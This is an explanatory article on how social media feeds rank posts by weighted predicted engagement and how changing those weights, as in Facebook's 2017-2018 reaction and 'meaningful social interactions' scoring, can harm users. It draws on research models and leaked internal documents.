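# How changing the weights in a social media ranking formula can harm users

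## How a feed turns predicted actions into a ranking

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X shows to someone who opens its app. The list usually holds more posts than that person will ever look at, so the order of the posts largely determines which ones the person sees. Instagram, for example, reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds (Narayanan, 2023, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*).

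The simplest feed shows the newest posts first. Most large platforms have moved from that order to ranking posts by predicted engagement. Engagement means the recorded actions that users take on posts, such as likes, replies, shares, and seconds of viewing. A model estimates how likely a user is to take each action on a post. The platform multiplies each estimate by a number, called the action's weight, and adds up the results. Posts with the highest totals go to the top.

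Feeds used weights before they used prediction models. EdgeRank, Facebook's 2010 formula, combined a score for how much the user wanted to hear from the poster, a weight for the type of post, and the post's age. Engineers set the type weights by hand, based on what they thought people found engaging (photos more than text, for example). Machine learning models now predict what each user will engage with, but somebody still has to choose how much a comment should count relative to a like, or choose a goal from which software can work that out.

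### From a large pool to a short list

Platforms can't run their best models on every post, so engineers narrow the pool in stages. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages behind Google Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles and videos. A retrieval step gathers candidates. A fast pre-ranking model scores them roughly and keeps thousands of them. Slower, more accurate models score those, and a re-ranking step then makes final changes to add variety, apply business rules and remove duplicates. Instagram's feed works in a similar way. Its late-stage ranking scores a few hundred candidates each time a user requests the feed, according to *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers. Instagram also uses weighted formulas in the earlier stages, so weights can affect which posts reach late-stage ranking as well as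 their order there.

To predict actions, engineers train models on the platform's records of which posts it showed to whom, what those posts were like, and what the viewers did. *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, Dean Eckles's 2021 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, gives the example of a viewer who often comments on posts involving a particular person. The model will predict a higher probability of a comment the next time that person appears. The same method can predict unwelcome events, such as hiding a post or unfollowing its poster. It can also predict opinions if the platform asks a sample of users whether a post was informative, then trains a model on their answers to predict what everyone else would have answered.

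Most of these probabilities are small. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5%. If comments are much rarer than likes, a formula that added up the raw probabilities would rank posts almost entirely by likes. A rare action therefore needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the ranking.

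### The weighted sum

The general formula, as Eckles gave it to the Senate, is:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + … + w(hide) × P(hide)

Here P is the predicted probability of an action and w is its weight. Hiding a post normally has a negative weight, so a post that the user would probably hide loses points. Meta calls this formula a "value model", and Google calls the weights "fusion weights". *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues at ShareChat, 2024) calls the method scalarisation and describes it as the most common approach in practice.

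The best-known example comes from a leak. In late 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, reported on an internal TikTok document that explained the company's algorithm to its less technical employees. Gizmodo reprinted the equation:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

A TikTok spokesperson confirmed that the document was authentic. The document describes the equation as "highly simplified" but says it follows the same logic as the real one. The Times did not define the symbols, but *What Makes TikTok Tick* gives the natural reading, in which P and E are predictions and each V is a weight, the value that the company puts on an action. Playtime is an amount of time, while the other three predictions are probabilities, so V(playtime) is a value per second (or per minute), and comparing its size directly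 with V(like) would not be very informative. Eckles noticed that the reported formula apparently had no term for negative reactions or survey answers.

Platforms rarely rank posts by the sum alone. They apply rules to stop one poster or one format from filling the screen, and they demote posts by lowering the score of any that a classifier or rule marks as low quality or harmful. Small demotions can have large effects. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and found that a 10% cut in each user's chance of seeing it hardly changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures are specific to his toy model, which he uses to show that reach does not fall in proportion to the cut. The formula is also often more complicated than a simple sum. Instagram multiplies some groups of terms together. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content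 Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), co-written by staff from several platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms, or weights that vary with context.

The formula, including its actions, weights and later adjustments, is the platform's utility function. It defines what counts as a good feed for ranking, which may differ from what is good for the user. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a system on Twitter that treated a click on "See less often" as a sign that the user did not value a post. Its designers chose not to judge the system by engagement figures alone, because if engagement and value are different, a rise in engagement does not prove that users are getting more value.

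### Two posts and two sets of weights

The numbers in this example are invented. A feed is ranking two posts for a user. Post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is a furious complaint about local politics. The weights are for a like, an angry reaction and a comment, in that order.

| | P(like) | P(angry) | P(comment) | Score with weights 1, 1, 5 | Score with weights 1, 5, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
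| Post A | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.251 | 0.355 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.20 + 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.251 and B scores 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.18, so the photo ranks first. With the second set, A scores 0.20 + 0.005 + 0.15 = 0.355 and B scores 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.50, so the complaint ranks first. The user's predicted behavior is the same under both sets. She is four times as likely to like the photo as the complaint, and the chance of an angry reaction to the complaint is only 3%.

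Raising the comment weight from 5 to 15 or the angry weight from 1 to 5 is enough on its own to put B, the complaint, ahead of A. A leads whenever 0.15 × w(like) is greater than 0.029 × w(angry) + 0.01 × w(comment). With only the comment weight raised, A scores 0.351 and B scores 0.38. With only the angry weight raised, A scores 0.255 and B scores 0.30. If both weights had been raised, an engineer who restored only the angry weight would therefore still see the complaint ranked first.

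Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every post's score by that number, so the order stays the same. With weights of 10, 50 and 150, for example, the posts score 3.55 and 5.0. Only the ratios between weights affect the order, which is why Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, fix the overall size of the weights at 1 in their mathematical model and study only the proportions. Weights of 1, 5 and 15 are the same policy as weights of 0.2, 1 and 3, so the change in the example can be correctly described either as raising the weights on anger and comments or as cutting the weight on likes (and, relative to anger, the weight on comments).

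The rule holds for a plain weighted sum, but it can fail if the formula includes a term that does not grow with the weights. Suppose a classifier subtracts a fixed 0.2 from post B's score. With weights of 1, 5 and 15, B falls to 0.30 and the photo leads. With weights ten times as large, B scores 4.8 and the photo 3.55, so the penalty no longer puts B behind. A demotion that halves B's score would have the same effect on the ranking at either scale.

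The ratios between weights also affect users differently. Chen and colleagues report that on Instagram, the predicted probability of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. In their account, this gives likes extra weight in the score of every candidate post when the viewer is someone who likes posts often. Their remedy keeps the raw prediction and adds a separately weighted term for how far the prediction exceeds the viewer's usual rate (or that of the post, or of the other candidates).

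### What reweighting is, and what it is not

Reweighting means changing the weights while the prediction models and the available posts stay the same. At Instagram, engineers write the formula as a configuration, which needs no training, so they can add or remove a term within hours.

Retraining a model changes the predictions but not the weights. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn updates its feed models every day on new interactions, so scores there shift daily even if nobody changes a weight. A new demotion lowers posts based on how a classifier rates them, regardless of what the user would have done. Switching ranking off removes the predictions, the weights and much else at once. Facebook and Instagram did roughly this for some users in 2020, and time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively,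 on average over three months, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. These effects are large, but they are weak evidence on whether a comment should count five or fifteen times as much as a like, because the ranked and unranked feeds differed in so many other ways.

In practice, changes to the models and changes to the weights are hard to separate. Wu and colleagues explain that any structural change to the models invalidates the old settings and forces engineers to tune the weights again. A new model and new weights can therefore easily launch together. Even if engineers change only the weights, the model's predictions may soon change too, because users see and react to different posts, and a model that trains every day learns from those reactions.

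### Who sets the weights

Employees typically choose the weights. Milli and colleagues write that they base their choices on the results of A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users the changed system and compares them with users on the old one. Eckles told the Senate that managers sometimes choose weights by judgement alone, and that in other cases a company picks the weights that maximise one measure while keeping another, such as revenue, above a minimum.

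Software now does much of the searching for better weights. Meta tunes Instagram's weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. Jeunen and colleagues built a system that learns the weights most likely to raise a long-term "North Star" measure, such as how many users keep coming back. At Google Discover, agents running on Google's Gemini language model propose new settings, filter out the weak ones and prepare the A/B tests.

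With this kind of search, people choose the measures instead of the weights. For Google's system, they decide which measures are primary, to be raised, and which are secondary, to be kept above a floor. TikTok's leaked document listed four goals: value to the user, long-term value to the user, value to creators and value to the platform. It also described adding daily active users as the "ultimate goal". If nobody has turned a harm into a measure, the search has no way to avoid it.

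### The harms at issue

The most discussed harm is hostile or false content. Facebook once gave its emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, and internal evidence linked the heavy weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality posts.

Users can also come to like a feed less even if none of its posts are false or cruel. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it. Weights that reward engagement will therefore push the feed towards posts that users would rate poorly if asked.

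Regret takes longer to show. Narayanan describes a TikTok user who lingers on an angry video and enjoys it but regrets it later, and another who decides after six months that an app was entertaining but did them no lasting good. The second kind of regret is very hard to trace to a weight, because the platform will have made many other changes in those six months.

Shifts in attitudes are the most contested effect of ranking. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook assigned over a million Americans to a ranking that boosted hard news from established outlets. According to a preliminary analysis, this increased political knowledge, changed policy preferences and raised turnout. But the experiment boosted a category of post and did not test the weights on likes or comments. In the experience of the platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues brought together, changes in ranking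 seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to detect, though smaller effects could still exist.

Finally, a change can improve the average while harming a minority of users. Suppose new weights make the feed one point better for 95 users in every 100 and ten points worse for the other five. The average rises by 0.45 points, and a team that looks only at the average will launch the change. Total engagement can be even more misleading, because a small fraction of users commonly accounts for most of the activity, so the total mainly reflects how the change affected them.

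## Choosing how much each action should count

Milli and colleagues wrote one of the few mathematical studies of how to choose weights. They use a model small enough to solve exactly and derive a rule for dividing weight among actions. The rule often gives the most weight to an action that is not the best guide to what users value.

### One user and two producers

In the model, two producers each offer one post to one user. A producer is anyone who makes posts. On reflection the user would value one post more than the other, and the feed serves her well if that post ranks first. The platform cannot observe value. It has a prediction for each action she might take on each post, and every prediction is the sum of four parts:

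prediction = value + bias + noise + producer effort

Value is the same for every action. Bias depends on both the action and the post. For example, a photo of a car crash may hold the attention of people who would rather not have seen it. Noise is the error that comes from training a model on limited data. Effort is whatever the producer does to attract an action without improving the post, such as writing a clickbait title.

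An action's value-faithfulness is how much higher its expected prediction is for the better post than for the worse one, before either producer makes any effort. If the probability of a like is 0.30 for the better post and 0.10 for the worse one, likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.20. If the probabilities of a click are 0.50 and 0.45, clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.05. When users take an action more often on the worse post, the platform can count the absence of the action instead.

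Variance measures how noisy the predictions of an action are, meaning how much they would change if engineers trained the model on a different sample. Predictions of rare actions tend to be noisier because the model has fewer examples to learn from. Milli and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it, because viewing data was far more plentiful.

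Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for a producer to inflate an action artificially. It matters to producers, but in this model it doesn't affect the best weights for the user. Inflating an action is equally hard for both producers, so they do it to the same extent and their efforts cancel out.

### Why noisy actions should count for less

If we ignore effort, the better post leads on average by the sum of each action's weight times its value-faithfulness. Noise can eliminate this lead, so the probability that the better post ranks first depends on how large the average lead is compared with the typical error in it.

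Adding a little weight to an action increases the lead in proportion to the action's value-faithfulness. It also increases the variance of the score, in proportion to the action's own variance times the weight it already has. At the best weights, the last bit of weight on every action must buy the same lead per unit of added variance, since otherwise moving weight from one action to another would help. This condition gives the theorem:

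best weight on an action ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that shares have a value-faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4, while likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. Dividing value-faithfulness by variance gives 2 for shares and 5 for likes, or 0.29 and 0.71 when scaled to add up to 1. The table compares these weights with some alternatives. The typical error is the standard deviation of the difference between the two posts' scores.

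| Weight on shares | Weight on likes | Average lead | Typical error | Better post ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 81% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 87% |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 88% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 92% |

Weights of 0.62 and 0.38 are proportional to value-faithfulness alone. They give the better post a larger average lead than the best weights do, but they also add much more error, so the better post ranks first 88% of the time, compared with 92% for the best weights. Equal weights also do better than 88%. Using only shares, the more faithful action, is the worst choice in the table.

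The best weights also depend on how good the prediction models are. If engineers cut the variance of the share predictions from 0.4 to 0.1, the best weights become 0.62 on shares and 0.38 on likes, even though users have not changed. This is one reason to revisit the weights whenever a model improves, as engineers at Google Discover already have to do.

The rule also fits the common practice of giving rare actions large weights. If an action's predictions and their errors all shrink to a tenth, its value-faithfulness falls tenfold and its variance a hundredfold, so its best weight rises tenfold. In practice, the errors on a rare action usually shrink by less than that, so its best weight is smaller than this calculation gives.

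A platform can get some use from the rule without precise measurements. If one action is both less faithful and noisier than another, it should have the lower weight, assuming the predictions are on comparable scales. Milli and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to rule out sets of weights before testing, since trying every combination on live users is impractical.

The theorem covers only two posts and assumes that prediction errors for different actions are independent, which may not hold when a single model predicts all of them. Milli and colleagues also simulated longer lists. The rule came close to the best weights when all the valued posts attracted actions at the same average rates, but missed them by a clear margin when those rates varied between valued posts.

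### Measuring value-faithfulness

To use the rule, a platform needs independent evidence of what users value. Milli and colleagues suggest surveying users about whether they valued particular posts. The platform then compares how often people took an action on posts they valued and on posts they did not.

Suppose users rate 1,000 posts and say they valued 600 of them. They had liked 90 of the valued posts (15%) and 20 of the other 400 (5%), so likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.10. They had clicked on 240 of the valued posts (40%) and 140 of the others (35%), so clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.05.

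Copying the formula in the paper's appendix can put actions in the wrong order, because it divides both counts by the same total, while the definition in words calls for dividing each count by the size of its own group. In this example, the printed formula would give likes 0.07 and clicks 0.10, which reverses their order. The two versions are guaranteed to give the same order only if users valued half of the posts.

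*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* describes a statistical model that removes the need to set weights by hand. The model treats value as a hidden quantity and learns from data how each action relates to it. The designers supply one "anchor", an action whose relationship to value they are willing to assume, and the result depends on that anchor. Milli and colleagues think simple weights remain common because staff can understand and adjust them, and because people may be better than current automated methods at anticipating how producers will react.

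### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tried their rule on links shared on Facebook. Their data came from a collaboration between Facebook and Social Science One, an academic organisation, and covered about 70 million URLs that users had shared publicly at least 100 times. For each URL, the data included the number of views and reactions from groups of users defined by age, gender and political leaning. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy, which made some of them negative, so the researchers estimated the probability of each reaction with a regression method that allows for the noise.

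The test used 2017 data on six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The researchers had no survey answers, so they assumed that a love reaction meant one unit of value. They set the value of every other reaction to its correlation with love, and used the same correlations to estimate value-faithfulness. To estimate the noise, they drew 100 resamples from 1,000 URLs and measured how much the predictions for each reaction varied.

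They compared three sets of weights. One followed the theorem, one used value-faithfulness alone, and one copied Facebook's scheme at the time, which gave 1 point for a like and 5 for each other reaction. They estimated the first two sets from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's URLs, keeping only those with at least 100,000 views, which accounted for 90% of all views.

The theorem's weights produced more total user value than either alternative. The top-ranked URLs also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers. They came from higher-quality domains too, according to a score that combines several sets of expert ratings. The theorem's weights were highest for love and wow, while weights based on value-faithfulness alone were highest for love and like.

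The results for misinformation and domain quality are more persuasive than the result for user value, because neither was used to set the weights. The user value result depends on the assumption about love reactions, which shaped both the weights and the measure of user value. Widely seen URLs also tend to get more of every reaction, so even anger can correlate with love just because both rise with popularity. Finally, the measure of user value counted total reactions while the ranking used reactions per view, and this mismatch could explain part of the difference between the sets of weights.

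The test was also easier than real ranking. It used the same predicted reactions to a given URL for every user, so there was no personalization. The researchers used weights from the previous month but predictions from the month they were ranking. Nobody saw the new rankings, so the test could not show how users would have reacted to them or how publishers would have changed their headlines. The test is encouraging evidence that accounting for noise helps, but it is far from enough to show that these weights would have made Facebook's users better off.

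### When accurate predictions are not enough

More data reduces noise but not bias. A platform could predict every action perfectly and still serve people badly if they act against what they would want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will not refill it. A host who judges only by what the guest eats will bring more chips.

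In their model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. After each item, an impulsive side of her moves straight on to the next with probability p, which they call the moreishness of the content. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, her reflective side has a probability q of still wanting more, and once that interest ends she gains nothing further from the session. While it lasts, each item is worth v to her on average. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. On average:

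net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The second term in each formula covers the part of the session after she stops benefiting from it. This part adds to the session length and subtracts from her benefit. If her net benefit would be negative, she does not open the app. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
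|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A session of six items can mean that the user is better off than before (3.0) or much worse off (1.5), and the platform cannot tell which from session length alone. If it keeps making its content more moreish, engagement will climb steadily until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

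The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy. It fails because it treats what people do as proof of what they want, so better motives alone would not fix its weights. Engagement can also mislead even when no one acts on impulse. A long series of instructional videos can keep someone watching longer than a short series that would have answered her question, even though each video in the long series is worth less to her.

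Another difficulty is that most actions show what a user chose but not how much the choice mattered to them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at a time, each either popular or niche. Everyone finds the popular type fairly good. A small fraction of users love the niche type, and the rest mildly dislike it. Engagement is how often users choose either item over doing something else. If few enough users love the niche type, the platform maximizes engagement by never showing niche items.

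They compare that policy with one that starts by showing one item of each type, then switches to two popular items if the user's choices suggest she is not a niche fan. For a platform that places a high value on the future (a discount factor of 0.99), this second policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises user utility by 53.4%. For a platform that values only the present, it would lower engagement by 10.6% and raise utility by 29.3%.

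The size of the gain depends heavily on the model's assumption that the rarer the fans of niche content are, the more they value it. If 1 user in 100 is a fan, that user values the niche type at 99, while the popular type is worth 1 to everybody. Nearly all of the 53.4% gain therefore goes to a tiny minority. The model gives no reason to expect gains of that size on a real platform, but it shows how engagement can stay almost flat while value changes a great deal. Since the model has only one action, no choice of weights could fix the problem, and the platform has to show people things it does not yet expect them to choose.

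Adding more measures to the formula helps only if they cover what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes designers who care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but measure only the first two. To represent the trade-off forced by users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the four squared scores at 100. The best feed would score 5 on each, for a total of 20. Maximizing the two measured scores brings each to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14. Optimization helps at first and then does damage. In the paper's simulation, this happened whichever attributes the designers chose to measure.

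Even a direct penalty for harm can have no effect. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a paper with co-authors at Meta, consider a platform that never recommends harmful items, though users who reject its suggestions may find some elsewhere. The platform maximizes the probability of a click minus λ times the probability of harm, where λ is the weight on harm. If a fixed share h of the users who look elsewhere end up with something harmful, the probability of harm is h × (1 − P(click)). The platform's goal then works out as:

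(1 + λh) × P(click) − λh

This is highest when the probability of a click is highest, whatever the size of λ, so the platform would make the same recommendations with an enormous penalty as with none. The result depends on users' tastes staying fixed. If their tastes drift towards what they consume, the recommendations that get the most clicks today may lead to more harm later, and the penalty starts to matter. The model also leaves out harmful posts on the platform itself, where a penalty could directly affect the ranking. Still, the result is a good reason to check that a new term changes the order of posts before counting it as a safeguard.

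### The case for using engagement

Engagement data is still useful. In the model of Milli and colleagues, every action with positive value-faithfulness gets some weight, even if that faithfulness is weak. In the worked example, dropping likes because shares were more faithful would have cut the chance of a correct ranking from 92% to 81%. Platforms also collect far more engagement data than survey answers, so a formula based only on surveys would also have a serious noise problem.

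Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing engagement is nearly the best policy for users when no content is very moreish (p is low) and all content has roughly the same value per item (v). Their theorem implies that if p is never above 0.05, v stays within 0.01 of 1.5, and the best session for the user lasts six items, she loses at most 0.20 out of a possible benefit of about 3. If v can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the limit on her loss rises to about 1.3. A real feed mixes trivial posts with important ones, so the condition of roughly equal value looks hard to meet.

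Moreishness and value can also rise together, since a post that grabs attention may be more enjoyable on reflection too. In that case, increasing engagement helps users up to a point and hurts them beyond it. The dispute is therefore largely empirical, and the answer depends on the particular feed and its current weights. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest settling it with surveys. The platform can rely on its engagement data if changes that raise engagement also tend to raise satisfaction, but it should count engagement for less if satisfaction tends to fall.

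### How ShareChat learns its weights

Jeunen and colleagues describe how automatic tuning works in practice at ShareChat, whose model predicts nine actions, including likes, shares and views. Before automatic tuning, engineers searched for the weights that gave the highest correlation with retention, meaning whether users come back. They then adjusted those weights by hand through several rounds of live experiments. The manual adjustment worked but was slow and expensive.

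To learn better weights, the team gave randomly varied weights to 4.5 million users and recorded their behavior for three weeks. Software can use this data to estimate how a new set of weights would perform before anyone uses it. The estimate relies most on users whose random weights were close to the new ones, so it is unreliable if there were few such users. The software therefore picks the weights with the best lower confidence bound instead of the best average, which makes it less likely to choose weights that looked good by luck.

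Suppose engineers vary eight weights, choosing each one uniformly at random from a range around its current value. Only about one user in six will have all eight weights within the inner 80% of their ranges, so most users get at least one weight near an extreme. Jeunen and colleagues recommend drawing weights from a bell-shaped distribution instead, which keeps more of the trials close to the current settings.

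Retention was too noisy a target. The estimates for the new weights were so uncertain that they allowed for an increase in retention of up to 300%, which no change in recommendations could plausibly cause. The team replaced retention with a "learnt reward", a combined measure fitted to past A/B tests to detect progress towards the company's long-term goal more reliably. They then tested the new weights against the old ones for two weeks on each of two short-video platforms. Platform A used one set of weights throughout, and platform B used different weights for different feeds. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the change in each measure.

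| Measure | Platform A (6.4 million users) | Platform B (10 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The method raised its target on both platforms, but the gains were small, and on platform A even 6.4 million users were not enough to show whether next-day retention had risen or fallen. Jeunen and colleagues describe the gains in time and retention as an important improvement to users' experience, but they did not ask users for their opinion in the experiments. Of the four measures, the learnt reward is built to predict the company's long-term goal, and the others track how much people use the app.

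Retention is a better guide to value than session length because people can stay away from an app that makes them worse off, but it is still a coarse guide. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user comes back whenever her expected benefit is above zero, so she returns to both the feed that gives her 0.5 and the one that gives her 3.0.

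## Facebook's changes of 2017 and 2018, and what followed

In 2017, Facebook gave a like a weight of 1 and any other reaction a weight of 5, the weights that Milli and colleagues compared with their own. In January 2018, the company built a much larger points system around these weights, called meaningful social interactions (MSI). Leaked internal documents describe how staff chose the points and what they learned afterwards, in more detail than for any comparable change at another platform.

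### Five points for a reaction

In 2016, Facebook gave users five alternatives to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its ranking algorithm counted each of them as five likes, according to the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like", so the post had probably made a stronger impression. Publicly, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

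Facebook also often set very high weights on features it wanted people to adopt. At one point it weighted live video up to 600 times the normal level, which, according to one document, helped several low-quality videos go viral extremely fast. Weights chosen to promote a button or format aren't estimates of how much users value the boosted posts.

At least one employee saw the problem early. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes a staff member asking, "to play devil's advocate", whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. Another message warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible.

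The angry reaction was also ambiguous. Mark Zuckerberg once suggested in a public reply that users could click it to show dislike, but the ranking system counted those clicks as a reason to show them more posts of the same kind.

### Choosing the points in a month

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, the everyday updates people write themselves, also fell, continuing a decline of several years. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) quote a data scientist who wrote in 2020 that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined". Staff suspected that professional content, especially video, was crowding out posts from friends.

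In November 2017 the News Feed team decided to make meaningful interactions its goal. It had little more than a month to work out how much each interaction should count. In the CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes the team's methods, drawing on an internal note dated 21 December 2017.

Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers suggested that the person behind an interaction mattered more than its type. Many users cared little about having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. The company also analysed experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of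 feedback.

These methods measure what a comment is worth to the people who write and receive it, or how well it encourages them to post again, but a ranking formula decides what a third person sees. A long comment may delight a new parent who posted a baby photo, but one under a news story may be an insult aimed at a stranger. Speaking to CNN, Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society similarly criticized the note for not mentioning asking people about the content of the posts or comments themselves. In the terms of the previous section, Facebook had not measured value-faithfulness, because it had not checked whether comments were more common on posts that viewers valued.

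### The launch and the point values

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who then ran the News Feed, said the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Posts from friends and family would also take priority over public content. He warned that Pages, the accounts of publishers, businesses and public figures, could lose reach, particularly if people rarely reacted to their posts or commented on them. Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

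Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it, and he cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people. Internally, staff gave both well-being and commercial reasons. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The evidence suggests that the company had both motives and thought at the time that the change would serve both.

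The table gives the points for the first half of 2018.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an invitation | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 in Metz's account, 30 in Hagey and Horwitz's |
| Short comment | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A reshare or message also qualified if it included a photo or video. The figure for short comments comes from Merrill and Oremus, who found that even a comment of a single full stop earned 15 points until 2020. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Post's reporting, dates the range of 15 to 30 points for comments to January 2018. The two figures for an RSVP may come from different versions of the scheme.

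Strictly, these points belonged to a metric that Facebook used to judge the feed's success. The ranking system favoured posts that it predicted would earn many points, so the points worked much like weights. But the documents don't show that every number in the ranking formula matched the table, and the formula contained many other terms.

Facebook multiplied the points for each interaction by a figure for how close the two people were. The figure was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. This reflected the survey finding that people cared most about who was interacting with them. But a significant comment from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. If interactions between friends counted in full, a friend's heart emoji was worth 5 points and a friend's like 1, so arguments between strangers counted for more than either, even after the reduction.

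Facebook called another part of the system "downstream MSI". It ranked a post higher in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again, even if those people were strangers to the viewer.

### Effects on use

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Hagey and Horwitz report that in August 2018 tests, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz describes a November 2019 research note that called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018 and listed time spent viewing the News Feed among the measures that rose. The two accounts differ on time spent, perhaps because they refer to different tests or different measures of time, so the effect is unclear.

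The results also varied by country. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased how often people opened the app. About a year after launch, the commercial case for these weights had therefore weakened, regardless of any harm they did.

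### What Facebook's researchers found

The first sign of trouble came in the summer of 2018, when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and many said that the quality of their feeds had declined. Survey answers are more direct evidence of what users think than comment counts are. But the decline may have had other causes, such as the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, which had damaged Facebook's reputation that spring. According to another memo, users considered content from close connections more trustworthy and more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. The emphasis on friends therefore seems to have had some of its intended effect.

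In November 2018 a researcher circulated a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" It found that links to BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when the posts containing them had more negative comments. The pattern also held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher concluded that Facebook's financial incentives for publishers did not match its mission. Haugen's lawyers used the finding to argue that Facebook had misled investors about MSI, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*.

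The correlation is weaker than the memo's title suggests. Popularity alone could produce it, as with the reactions to links that Milli and colleagues studied. A provocative headline might also attract both hostility and traffic in a feed that showed the newest posts first. The memo shows that a publisher could see the two rising together, which is itself an incentive, but it can't show how much of the traffic the weights caused.

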